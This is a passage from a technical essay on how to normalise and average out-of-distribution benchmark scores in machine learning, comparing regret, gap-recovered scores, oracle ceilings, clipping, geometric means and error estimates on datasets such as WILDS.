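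Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which the two criteria select different models. One distribution always produces the label 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The choice is between a model that always predicts 0.3 and one that always predicts 0.6, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label.

| Model | Risk, constant label | Risk, noisy label | Highest risk | Highest regret |
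|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Predicts 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

On the noisy distribution, even a model that predicted the true mean of 0.5 would have a risk of 0.25. Nearly all the risk there is noise, but it is large enough to make 0.6 the better choice when predictions are compared by their highest risk. Compared with 0.3, predicting 0.6 lowers the risk by 0.03 on the noisy labels and raises it by 0.21 on the constant ones. The better choice by regret is 0.3, which is 0.2 away from both true means.

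The same reasoning applies to regression. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, consider environments in which the label is $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and a variance $\sigma^2$ that differs between environments. The mean squared error of a model $h$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - h(X))^2] = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[(f(X) - h(X))^2].$$

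If $\mathcal{H}$ contains the true function $f$, the lowest possible error is $\sigma^2$, and regret is the second term. Using regret also helps with environments absent from the training data. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the true function in a new environment is a weighted average of those in the training environments. Freni and colleagues show that a model's regret there cannot exceed its highest regret across the training environments, provided $\mathcal{H}$ contains all such averages. Squared error has no such guarantee when noise levels differ, because the new environment may be noisier.

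For accuracy, subtraction is not enough. Suppose a random share $\eta$ of the labels in a two-class test set are flipped, and a method identifies the true class with probability $q$. Its measured accuracy is

$$A = q(1-\eta) + (1-q)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,q.$$

Noise therefore shifts accuracies and compresses the differences between them, but this transformation has the form $ax + b$, so it leaves the gap-recovered score unchanged. The next table shows a method that identifies the true class 80% of the time, with chance as the floor.

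| Flipped labels | Accuracy | Ceiling | Regret | Ratio score | Gap-recovered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 65 | 75 | 10 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The method is equally good at the task in both rows, and only the gap-recovered score reflects this. Regret halves and the ratio score rises, so both make the method look better on the noisier labels.

One objection is that labelling errors are rarely random. If all the flipped labels in the second row belonged to images that the method classifies correctly, its accuracy would be 55% and its gap-recovered score 0.20. If as many as possible belonged to images that it gets wrong, its accuracy would be 95% and its gap-recovered score 1.80. These are extreme cases, but errors that follow a pattern do occur, such as wildlife photographs labelled with an animal's name after the animal has left. The best reply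 is to measure the ceiling instead of calculating it from the noise rate. An oracle trained on the same kind of labels can learn predictable errors, and its accuracy then reflects them. That ceiling is realistic for a model with information about how the test data were labelled, but methods without test data lack that information.

Dividing can also change which solution scores best. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) study principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few directions that keep as much of the variance as possible. They look for one set of directions that works for several domains. Regret cancels unequal noise here too. However, they prove that dividing each domain's result by that domain's total variance can change which directions are best for the worst domain. Division stops domains with unusually large or small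 variance from dominating, but the results become proportions and are no longer in the original units.

The same happens in the running example. M1's highest regret is 15 points and M2's is 24, both on dataset A, so M1 is better in the worst case. When regret is divided by the gap between chance and the oracle, M1's highest value is 0.40, on dataset B, and M2's is 0.30, on A, so M2 is better. Both measures remove the unavoidable error, so removing it does not determine the ranking.

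### Whether the ceiling is within reach

Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case in which regret makes the worse choice. There are three models and two distributions.

| Model | Risk on $P_1$ | Risk on $P_2$ | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $h_3$ | slightly over 0.5 | 0.4 | slightly over 0.5 | slightly over 0.5 |

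Regret selects $h_2$ because it is negligibly better than $h_3$ on $P_1$, although $h_3$ has less than half the risk of $h_2$ on $P_2$. The reference on $P_1$ is $h_1$, which is perfect there and useless on $P_2$. Neither $h_2$ nor $h_3$ can come close to $h_1$ on $P_1$, so both have high regret there, which hides the large difference between them on $P_2$.

An oracle can be the same kind of specialist. It learns from the test distribution and does not have to work anywhere else, so its accuracy may be out of reach for a method that has to do without test data. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, calculate how far out of reach it can be. Let $D$ be the domain that an example comes from. The best domain-blind classifier gives the most likely label for an input averaged over all domains, and the best domain-aware classifier gives the most likely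 label in the domain at hand:

$$f_{\text{blind}}(x) = \arg\max_k P(Y=k \mid X=x), \qquad f_{\text{aware}}(x,d) = \arg\max_k P(Y=k \mid X=x, D=d).$$

The two can differ when the same input has different likely labels in different domains, which Zhu and colleagues call posterior drift. Their theorem covers any extra information about the domain. If that information is the domain itself, the theorem gives

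$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,D)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{blind}} \neq f_{\text{aware}}\}\big] \;\leq\; R_{\text{blind}} - R_{\text{aware}} \;\leq\; P(f_{\text{blind}} \neq f_{\text{aware}}).$$

Here $R$ is the error rate, and the margin $\gamma(x,d)$ is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely. The proof compares the classifiers on each input. If they agree, they are equally likely to be right. If they disagree, the domain-blind classifier chooses at best the second most likely label, so its probability of being right is lower by at least the margin and at most 1.

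Suppose that annotators in two countries label sentences as positive or negative, and that each country supplies half the data. All annotators agree on 80% of the sentences. The other 20% are ambiguous, and annotators in one country call them positive 90% of the time while those in the other call them negative 90% of the time. A classifier that is given the country can score $80 + 18 = 98\%$, and the best classifier without it scores $80 + 10 = 90\%$. The two classifiers disagree on 10% of all cases, with a margin of 0.8, so the theorem gives a gap of between 8 and 10 points. If the domain-aware score is the ceiling, the best possible domain-blind classifier has a ratio score of 0.92 and closes 83% of the gap between chance and the ceiling.

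The shortfall also depends on which country the benchmark uses for testing. The domain-blind classifier scores 98% in one country and 82% in the other, whichever label it gives the ambiguous sentences.

Zhu and colleagues derive a simpler bound for cases where the margin is at least $\gamma$ for every input. If two domains drawn independently for the same input have different best labels with probability at least $\epsilon$, the gap is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, so the gap is at least 4 points. The gap is zero if a single classifier is best in every domain. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is true of the usual image benchmarks, because a picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph, a painting or a sketch.

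Their experiments compare ordinary training on pooled data with training in which the model also receives a description of the domain.

| Data | Description of the domain | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment labels from individual annotators | Annotator's demographic profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS, objects in four visual styles | Name of the style | 98.6 | 98.6 |

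If the last column supplied the ceilings, the ordinary models would have ratio scores of 0.54, 0.98 and 1.00. The gain for annotators is surprisingly large for profiles that contain only facts such as age, income and politics. A dozen such facts may nearly identify a person, so the size of this gain is probably not typical. The gain on Amazon reviews is about as large as the uncertainty in the ordinary model's accuracy. The PACS result is for a large pretrained network. Smaller networks gained up to 1.6 points from knowing the style, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the networks' limited capacity rather than to any difference in the correct labels.

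Colored MNIST is an image benchmark with posterior drift. An oracle can score 90% on it from the reversed colours. If that score were the ceiling, a model that read every digit perfectly would have a ratio score of only 0.83.

Posterior drift, a change in how the label depends on the input, appears to be common in tabular data such as medical or census records. In *INCONVENIENT*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) cite WhyShift, an earlier benchmark in which it was the dominant kind of shift on many real tasks. Their own benchmark keeps the test population fixed and makes the training data unrepresentative. An algorithm selects training rows from each of 200 datasets until a linear model fitted to those rows exaggerates, weakens or reverses the relationship between chosen features and the label. The reference is the same kind of model trained on a random sample of the population.

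This reference can be impossible to reach from the biased rows alone. If income falls with education in the selected rows, researchers cannot tell from those rows that it rises in the population. They can correct for selection that depends only on the inputs by giving under-represented rows more weight, but the sample alone is not enough to correct for selection that depends on how inputs and labels are related. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues designed the benchmark partly to test whether the general knowledge in language models can supply the missing information.

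The strongest reply to these objections is that methods without test data have sometimes reached the ceiling. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) altered training data to randomise misleading differences between domains but keep useful ones. For the tumour images of Camelyon17, they varied the colours of the tissue stain. For the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, they pasted animals only onto other backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species, because habitat is a useful clue. They also pasted bird calls into other recordings from the same region.

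| Dataset | Best earlier result | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| iWildCam | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The Camelyon17 result is well above the mixed-to-test reference of 82.9%, so this ceiling was reachable. The iWildCam result of 36.5 is still far below the 47.0 that ordinary training achieved on familiar cameras. A better method may close that gap, or closing it may require data from the new cameras.

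Gao and colleagues also explain how a ceiling can be unattainable in practice even without posterior drift. In their mathematical model, a useful feature of a domain, such as its habitat, can coincide with an irrelevant one, such as the number of trees in the background. With few training domains, a model cannot learn which feature matters. More photographs from the same cameras do not help, because the features coincide across cameras. BirdCalls has nine training microphones and Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so on such datasets a method may need outside knowledge like that which Gao and colleagues built into their augmentations.

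An unreachable ceiling distorts comparisons between datasets, although it does not affect the ranking of methods on one dataset. Suppose the best domain-blind classifier in the running example could match the oracle's score of 90 on dataset A, but could score only 76 on dataset B, where the oracle scores 80. M2's accuracy of 74 on B would then represent $24/26$, or 92%, of the attainable improvement over chance, while M1's result on A would still represent 81%, even though their normalised scores are nearly equal at 0.800 and 0.813.

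### Whether equal fractions are equal achievements

Even if the ceiling is reachable, going from 50% to 60% of a gap is not obviously as much of an achievement as going from 90% to 100%. On dataset A, with chance as the floor, the gap is 80 points. Going from 50% to 60% of it raises accuracy from 50 to 58, and going from 90% to 100% raises it from 82 to 90. Both steps add eight correct answers per hundred, but the first removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable errors and the second removes all of them.

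Which step matters more depends on the purpose. The last errors are often the hardest to remove because methods tend to solve the easy cases first. A logit scale would count the upper step as larger because it stretches differences near 100%. But which step is harder to make depends on the dataset. If most errors have a single cause, one change can remove many of them at once, as varying the stain colours did for Camelyon17.

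How hard a given score is to reach also depends on the intensity of the shift. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, tested this by adding noise to images of handwritten digits. They made ten noisy versions of the dataset, increasing the standard deviation of the noise in steps of 0.08, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained models on clean digits and digits with the lowest noise level, using ERM or one of more than 20 robust methods. The next table gives accuracies at three higher noise levels for a small convolutional network and the much larger ResNet-50. Mixup blends pairs of training images, CAD discourages features that reveal an image's domain, and SD penalises very large network outputs.

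| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| SD | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

With the small network, CAD leads Mixup at level 4 by less than the variation between models, but trails it by more than ten points at level 6. With ResNet-50, ERM and SD are almost equal at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6. Neither difference would be visible in a benchmark that used only level 4. Part of the decline from level 4 is due to selection, because Li and colleagues averaged the three models of each method that did best at that level. But selection cannot easily explain why methods that were nearly equal at level 4 declined at such different rates.

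Normalisation does not remove this problem, because it does not change how the methods rank at any one level of shift. If one dataset has a mild shift and another a strong one, a score of 0.8 may be routine on the first and exceptional on the second.

A model that does well under a strong shift may not do well under a mild one. Li and colleagues trained models on clean images together with strongly shifted ones. For noisy digits, this also made the models robust to all the milder noise levels. For rotated digits, adding the most rotated digits to the upright training set sometimes reduced accuracy on slightly rotated ones. For photographs darkened to imitate poor light, adding the darkest images lowered accuracy even on the original photographs.

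Pretrained models can be sensitive to very small shifts. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, and compared it with networks trained on the digits from scratch. With a ResNet-50 architecture, the two did equally well on clean digits, but CLIP fell more than 40 points behind at the lowest noise level, probably because such noise is rare in its pretraining images. Rotation is more common in those images, and CLIP was only slightly worse under mild rotation and much better under strong rotation.

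One response would be to compare datasets only at equal intensities, but different types of shift have no common scale. Li and colleagues order the levels within one type of shift, which doesn't show how to match an amount of noise with an angle of rotation. A more practical response is to report scores at several intensities wherever researchers can control the shift. In INCONVENIENT, they can control it by choosing how strongly the selected rows distort a relationship.

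The other possible reply is to narrow the meaning of "achievement". If it means only the share of recoverable accuracy that a method recovers, equal fractions are equal achievements by definition. But equal scores then no longer imply equal robustness or equally difficult progress.

### Which comparisons survive

How much of the argument a comparison needs depends on what it is meant to establish.

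| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| One method is better than another on a single dataset | Nothing beyond the raw accuracies |
| A method is closer to the reference on one dataset than on another | The ceiling removes unavoidable error |
| A method without test data could still improve by a certain amount | The ceiling removes unavoidable error and is within reach |
| Results on two datasets are equal achievements, or one method is more robust in general | All three premises |

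The comparison of infographics and quick drawings in DomainNet depends only on the premise about unavoidable error. The shift would still account for more of the loss on quick drawings than on infographics even if no method could reach either reference without test data.

In the running example, the scores of 0.813 and 0.800 likewise support the claim that M1 on dataset A and M2 on dataset B each close about four fifths of the gap between guessing and the oracle. Calling the two results equally good, or averaging each method's scores into a general ranking, would also require knowing that both oracles' performance is achievable and that the same fraction of the gap is equally hard to close on both datasets.

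## Averaging normalised scores over datasets

As long as the ceiling is above the floor, normalising cannot change the order of methods on a single dataset, so it affects a ranking only through the average over datasets. For two methods $i$ and $j$ on $n$ datasets, the difference between their mean gap-recovered scores is

$$\bar g_i - \bar g_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n} w_d\,(A_{i,d} - A_{j,d}), \qquad w_d = \frac{1}{C_d - F_d}.$$

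Ranking methods by mean normalised score gives the same order as ranking them by a weighted sum of raw accuracies, where each dataset's weight is one divided by its gap.

These weights can be very unequal. In WILDS, with ERM as the floor, the gap is 7.2 points on OGB-MolPCBA and 36.2 on CivilComments, so a point gained on OGB-MolPCBA counts five times as much as a point gained on CivilComments. If 0.01 of correlation on PovertyMap counts as a point, the three datasets with the narrowest gaps (OGB-MolPCBA, Py150 and RxRx1) have 54% of the total weight among the nine datasets used below, while CivilComments has 4%.

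These weights are not based on the importance of the tasks. One defence of them is that a point matters more when only a few points are available. But a gap can also be narrow because the shift does little harm, and such a dataset then gets a large weight in the average despite providing little evidence about robustness.

### Geometric means

A geometric mean removes the influence of the ceilings on the ranking. For ratio scores it is

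$$\left(\prod_{d=1}^{n} \frac{A_d}{C_d}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_d A_d\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_d C_d\right)^{1/n}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on the product of the raw accuracies. In the running example, M1's product is $75 \times 68 = 5{,}100$ and M2's is $66 \times 74 = 4{,}884$. M1 ranks above M2 whatever the ceilings are, so an error in an oracle's accuracy cannot change the ranking.

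The argument for geometric means comes from computer engineering. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, considered tests in which engineers run the same programs on several computers and divide the running times by those of a reference machine. The next table shows two machines from one of their examples, as reproduced by Smith (1988) in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. Times are in arbitrary units, and lower is better. The first program makes up 60% of the workload.

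| | Computer X | Computer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 |
| Program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 |
| Arithmetic mean after dividing by X's times | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Arithmetic mean after dividing by Y's times | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of the times | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| Arithmetic mean of the times | 28 | 38 |

When normalised times are averaged with the arithmetic mean, whichever of X and Y is the reference comes out faster. The geometric mean for Y is 0.87 times that for X whichever is the reference, and also when the times are not normalised. Fleming and Wallace therefore recommended the geometric mean for all normalised results.

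Smith replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Computer Y has the better geometric mean but takes longer to finish the workload, 38 units against 28. Smith proposed combining the raw times before normalising the total.

For accuracies, Smith's remedy adds up each method's gains over the floor across datasets and divides by the sum of the gaps. With ERM as the floor in the running example, M1 gains 18 points out of a possible 45 and scores 0.40, while M2 gains 15 and scores 0.33. Every method has the same denominator, so the ranking always matches that of the raw means. The remedy suits someone who cares equally about every correct answer, but it is unsuitable for WILDS because the total would add accuracies to F1 scores and correlations.

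A geometric mean also gives more weight to a percentage point gained on datasets where accuracy is lower. For example, raising accuracy from 10% to 11% on one dataset improves the mean as much as raising it from 70% to 77% on another.

With a geometric mean of gap-recovered scores, the gaps cancel in the same way but the floors do not. With ERM as the floor, the products of the gains are $15 \times 3 = 45$ for M1 and $6 \times 9 = 54$ for M2, so M2 leads at any ceiling. With an arithmetic mean, M2 loses its lead if the ceiling on dataset B rises from 80 to 85.

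However, gap-recovered scores can be zero or negative, and the geometric mean is then not meaningful. A method that matches ERM on one dataset gets an overall score of zero, however well it does on the others. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a method with accuracies of 55 on A and 60 on B would have a geometric mean of +0.24 despite being worse than ERM on both, with scores of −0.17 and −0.33. Adding a constant to make every score positive prevents this, but the gaps then no longer cancel and the ranking may depend on the constant.

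### Clipping at zero

Another way to deal with negative scores is to clip them, or replace them with zero. Clipping stops one very bad result from dominating an average, but it also hides cases where a method makes performance worse. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) used clipping in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* to report how much of a performance gap their method closes on tabular data.

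Their method, LoID, helps a regression model that has only unrepresentative training rows by extracting general knowledge from a language model. It gives the language model an unfinished sentence such as "The impact of age on income is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over ten phrasings, is the initial estimate of that feature's coefficient. The more this value varies between phrasings, the more easily the training rows can override the estimate.

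Rezaeimanesh and colleagues report that, on average over 15 datasets, LoID recovers 42% of the performance gap between an ordinary regression trained on unrepresentative rows and the same kind of regression trained on representative ones. That average counts the two datasets where LoID made predictions worse as zero. A footnote explains the clipping, and the text gives the true values, which are −1% for a dataset on bicycle hire and −131% for one on bank marketing. On the bank data, LoID lowered the AUROC from 0.780 to 0.652, and the gap was only 0.098. With the two negative values included, the mean is about 34%.

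The published results also allow the same calculation for two of the alternatives that Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tested. One starts every coefficient from a standard estimate centred on zero, and the other, AutoElicit, prompts a language model to state the estimates directly.

| Method | Mean gap closed, clipped | Mean gap closed, unclipped |
|---|---|---|
| LoID | 42% | 34% |
| Standard estimate | 18% | 11% |
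| AutoElicit | 17% | −43% |

LoID is best with or without clipping, though clipping understates its lead over AutoElicit. Clipping also makes AutoElicit look about as good as the standard estimate and clearly better than ordinary regression, even though AutoElicit does far more harm than good on average.

Clipping creates apparent gains even when a method has no effect. Suppose a method is really ERM under another name, and its measured score on each dataset varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected clipped score is

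$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, s)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 0.2, the method would appear to close 8% of the gap, and averaging over more datasets would not remove this bias.

The best argument for clipping is that people can use ordinary training instead wherever a new method fails, so a failure does them no harm. This is true only if they can find out in advance where the method will fail, which usually requires labelled data from the test distribution.

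### Robust training methods on WILDS

Clipping has an even larger effect on the WILDS results. Koh and colleagues tested IRM, which penalises features that behave differently across training domains, on nine of their ten datasets. They left out GlobalWheat because neither IRM nor CORAL adapts easily to object detection. The next table gives gap-recovered scores with ERM as the floor and the main ID references as the ceilings.

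| Dataset | Gap | ERM | IRM | IRM score | CORAL score | Group DRO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 18.1 | 53.8 | 52.4 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| PovertyMap | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.43 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| FMoW | 16.3 | 32.3 | 30.0 | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.9 | 70.3 | 64.2 | −0.27 | −0.47 | −0.08 |
| Py150 | 7.5 | 67.9 | 64.3 | −0.48 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
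| iWildCam | 16.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | −0.99 | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 7.2 | 27.2 | 15.6 | −1.61 | −1.29 | −0.67 |
| RxRx1 | 9.9 | 29.9 | 8.2 | −2.19 | −0.15 | −0.70 |
| Mean | | | | −0.62 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Mean, clipped at zero | | | | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

ERM, which scores zero on every dataset by definition, has the highest unclipped mean of the four methods and the lowest clipped mean. A reader who saw only the clipped means would conclude that all three robust methods help a little, but each did worse than ERM on at least seven of the nine datasets.

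IRM's clipped mean of 0.03 comes entirely from CivilComments, and that gain is probably not due to IRM's penalty. Koh and colleagues attribute it to their implementation, which samples each domain equally often and so gives more weight to the small groups on which ERM does badly.

RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA account for two thirds of the unclipped mean of −0.62, and without them the mean would be −0.26. IRM loses more points on iWildCam than on OGB-MolPCBA, 15.9 against 11.6, but its score is worse on OGB-MolPCBA because the gap there is less than half as wide. On RxRx1, IRM had an accuracy of only 9.9% on familiar experimental batches, where ERM had 35.9%, so it had largely failed to learn the task. Its score of −2.19 there therefore does not show that it is unusually sensitive to new batches.

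The choice of ceiling also affects the mean. With the train-to-train reference for RxRx1, the gap is 6.0 points instead of 9.9. This lowers IRM's score on that dataset to −3.62 and its mean over the nine datasets from −0.62 to −0.78.

A geometric mean would give an absurd result for IRM. Eight of its nine scores are negative, so the product of all nine is positive, and its ninth root is +0.38.

### The error of a gap-recovered score

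A gap-recovered score $s$ combines three measurements, and each has its own error. Differentiating the formula for $s$ shows how small changes in the three accuracies affect it:

$$ds = \frac{dA - s\,dC - (1-s)\,dF}{C-F}.$$

If the three errors are independent, their variances add after each coefficient has been squared:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) \approx \frac{\sigma_A^2 + s^2\sigma_C^2 + (1-s)^2\sigma_F^2}{(C-F)^2},$$

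where $\sigma_A$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_F$ are the standard deviations of the method, the ceiling and the floor. Errors in the ceiling hardly matter for a method close to the floor, and errors in the floor hardly matter for one close to the ceiling. For a method well below the floor, the floor's error counts more than the method's own.

CORAL on Camelyon17 is an example. Its accuracy is 59.5 with a standard deviation of 7.7 over ten training runs (replicates). The ceiling is 93.2 with a standard deviation of 5.2, and the ERM floor is 70.3 with one of 6.4. The score is $-10.8/22.9 = -0.47$, and

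$$\sigma_s \approx \frac{\sqrt{7.7^2 + (0.47)^2(5.2)^2 + (1.47)^2(6.4)^2}}{22.9} = \frac{\sqrt{59.3 + 6.0 + 88.7}}{22.9} \approx 0.54.$$

More than half of the variance comes from the floor. The 0.54 is the expected spread between single replicates. The standard error of a mean over ten replicates is $0.54/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.17, so CORAL probably is worse than ERM on this dataset, but it could easily have scored higher in a comparison based on one run of each. To test only whether two methods differ, it is better to compare their raw accuracies, since the ceiling then adds no error.

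The errors are not fully independent, because the ceiling and the floor come from the same ten ERM networks, tested on tissue from the training hospitals and on tissue from the new one. If a network's two accuracies are correlated, the variance has another term, $2s(1-s)\,\mathrm{Cov}(C,F)/(C-F)^2$. For CORAL, a positive correlation makes this term negative. The spread would be 0.45 with a perfect positive correlation and 0.62 with a perfect negative one, so the conclusion hardly changes.

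It changes more with the mixed-to-test ceiling, which comes from separately trained networks. That ceiling is 82.9 with a standard deviation of 9.8, and ERM's accuracy on the same nine slides is 71.0. If CORAL's accuracy on those slides were still 59.5, its score would be −0.97 with a standard error of 0.46. The gap between the ceiling and ERM's accuracy, which is the score's denominator, is only about three times its own standard error. The approximation is unreliable for gaps like this because some plausible values of the denominator are close to zero.

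PovertyMap violates independence in another way. Its standard deviations measure variation across five divisions of the data into training and test countries, which all methods share. Some divisions are harder than others for every method, so treating the errors as independent can exaggerate the uncertainty about which method is better, as Koh and colleagues point out. It is better to subtract ERM's result from the method's within each division and then measure how much the differences vary.

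Replicates from one study also leave out variation between studies. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), which proposes a method for reweighting training domains, reports an ERM worst-region accuracy of 30.7 on FMoW over five runs, compared with the 32.3 that Koh and colleagues obtained with a different network. This 1.6-point difference is a tenth of the 16.3-point gap between the 2021 floor and ceiling, so the newer ERM would score −0.10 on that scale instead of zero.

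### Alternatives to the plain mean

Several remedies reduce the influence of narrow gaps and extreme scores. The next table applies some of them to the WILDS scores. ERM would score zero in every row.

| Summary | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.62 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| Mean over datasets with a gap of at least 10 points | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Median | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
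| Mean without the two highest and two lowest scores | −0.40 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Wins minus losses against ERM | −6 | −3 | −6 |

CORAL does best of the three in every row, and none of them beats ERM. IRM is far behind Group DRO on the mean but level with it on the median and on wins minus losses.

A minimum-gap rule excludes datasets whose ceiling is too close to their floor. The table's 10-point threshold excludes RxRx1, whose gap is 9.9 points, as well as OGB-MolPCBA and Py150. Lowering the threshold to 9 points would bring RxRx1 back and change IRM's mean from −0.22 to −0.50. Researchers therefore need to set the threshold before they see the methods' results.

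A threshold in points also guards poorly against noise. IRM's score of −2.19 on RxRx1 has a spread of only about 0.18 across replicates, because accuracies on that dataset vary very little. The mixed-to-test gap on Camelyon17 is wider, at 11.9 points, but much less certain. If the purpose is to avoid unreliable denominators, the rule should require the gap to be several times its standard error.

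Any such rule also removes shifts that ordinary training already handles, so the average no longer describes shifts in general. WILDS consists only of datasets on which Koh and colleagues found a large drop in performance. They left out several shifts between users, periods and product categories in Amazon and Yelp reviews, where many of the drops were modest. They also left out records of police stops in New York, where models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups or locations did not help. An oracle would therefore have been no better than the floor. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also chose public datasets on which performance measurably declined.

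Selecting datasets by a noisy gap introduces a further bias. If ERM happens to do badly in the runs used to choose datasets, the gap looks wide and the dataset is more likely to be selected. Using those same runs as the floor then makes every robust method look better than it is. Measuring the floor again with new runs avoids this.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) examines which average to use in reinforcement learning, where researchers also normalise scores and combine them over many tasks. It finds that a few outlying tasks can dominate the mean, and that the ranking of algorithms can change with the summary statistic. Baselines make poor references in reinforcement learning too. On the ProcGen games, dividing scores by those of PPO, a standard training algorithm, gives a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few very large values.

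The median resists outliers but discards most of the information. With nine datasets, it is the score on one of them. IRM's median of −0.27 is its result on Camelyon17, the dataset with the most variable accuracies, while Group DRO's is its result on Py150. A method could also do much worse on the four datasets below its median without changing the median.

The 2021 paper recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The row without the two highest and two lowest scores is a rough equivalent for datasets. It uses more of the results than a median and still limits the effect of RxRx1. But discarding the extremes removes real failures as well as noise. IRM's results on RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA are both precise, and someone choosing a method would want to know about them.

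The paper also recommends reporting an interval with each average, using a stratified bootstrap. For normalised scores on several datasets, the procedure has four steps:

1. On each dataset, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement.
2. Do the same for the runs behind the ceiling and the floor, keeping results from the same network together.
3. Calculate the normalised scores and their average.
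4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Keeping results from the same network together in the bootstrap preserves the correlation between ceiling and floor, which the simple error formula leaves out. On average, the bootstrap variance of a mean over $n$ runs is $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, so with three runs, as on most WILDS datasets, the standard error is about 18% too small and the intervals are too narrow. The intervals also treat the list of datasets as fixed, so they do not show how the methods would do on a new dataset.

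Counting wins and losses avoids ceilings. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues) gives a method +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is more than one standard error above ERM's mean, −1 if it is more than one standard error below, and 0 otherwise, then adds up the scores. The last row of the table follows the same rule.

This score ignores the size of a difference. Ye and colleagues tested 16 methods on seven datasets. On the three datasets where a spurious correlation changes, IRM had the highest average accuracy, 73.0 against ERM's 63.1, but a score of 0. It beat ERM by 30 points on Colored MNIST (+1), trailed it by 1.8 points on a dataset of faces (−1) and was within ERM's error on the third (0). On the other four, which have new styles, places or hospitals, MMD shared the highest score, +2, although its average accuracy was below ERM's. It gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points over ERM on three datasets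 and lost 4.3 on the fourth.

The result also depends on how precisely ERM's accuracy is known. On PACS, ERM's standard error rounds to 0.0, so CORAL got +1 for a lead of 0.1 points, although its own standard error was 0.6. Ye and colleagues caution that the score does not show whether one algorithm is definitely better than another. They use it to compare types of shift. None of the methods consistently did better than ERM on both groups of datasets.

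The remaining remedy is to print the raw accuracies, floors and ceilings beside every normalised average, with their standard deviations and the number of runs. Readers can then choose their own weights, calculate any of these summaries, and update the scores when a reference changes. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that ERM with a pretrained ResNet-50 reaches 88.7% on Camelyon17, up from the 2021 figure of 70.3%. If the ceiling stayed at 93.2%, the gap would shrink from 22.9 points to 4.5, and each point of accuracy would add about five times as much to the normalised score.

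The paper's own method, DCCL, scores 96.7% on Camelyon17 and has a macro F1 of 32.7 on iWildCam, where ERM's score has hardly changed. DCCL's mean gap-recovered score over the two datasets is 0.63 with the 2021 floors and ceilings, and 0.93 with the newer floors and the same ceilings. A pretrained oracle would probably raise the Camelyon17 ceiling too, and only readers with the raw accuracies could then correct the score.

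## Separating robustness from accuracy in-distribution

A method can gain accuracy on shifted data simply by being a better classifier on all data. Normalised scores do not distinguish this from robustness, because they take no account of how accurate the method itself is in-distribution. The simplest measure that does is the retention ratio, a model's OOD accuracy divided by the same model's ID accuracy:

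$$\text{retention}(f) = \frac{A_{\text{OOD}}(f)}{A_{\text{ID}}(f)}.$$

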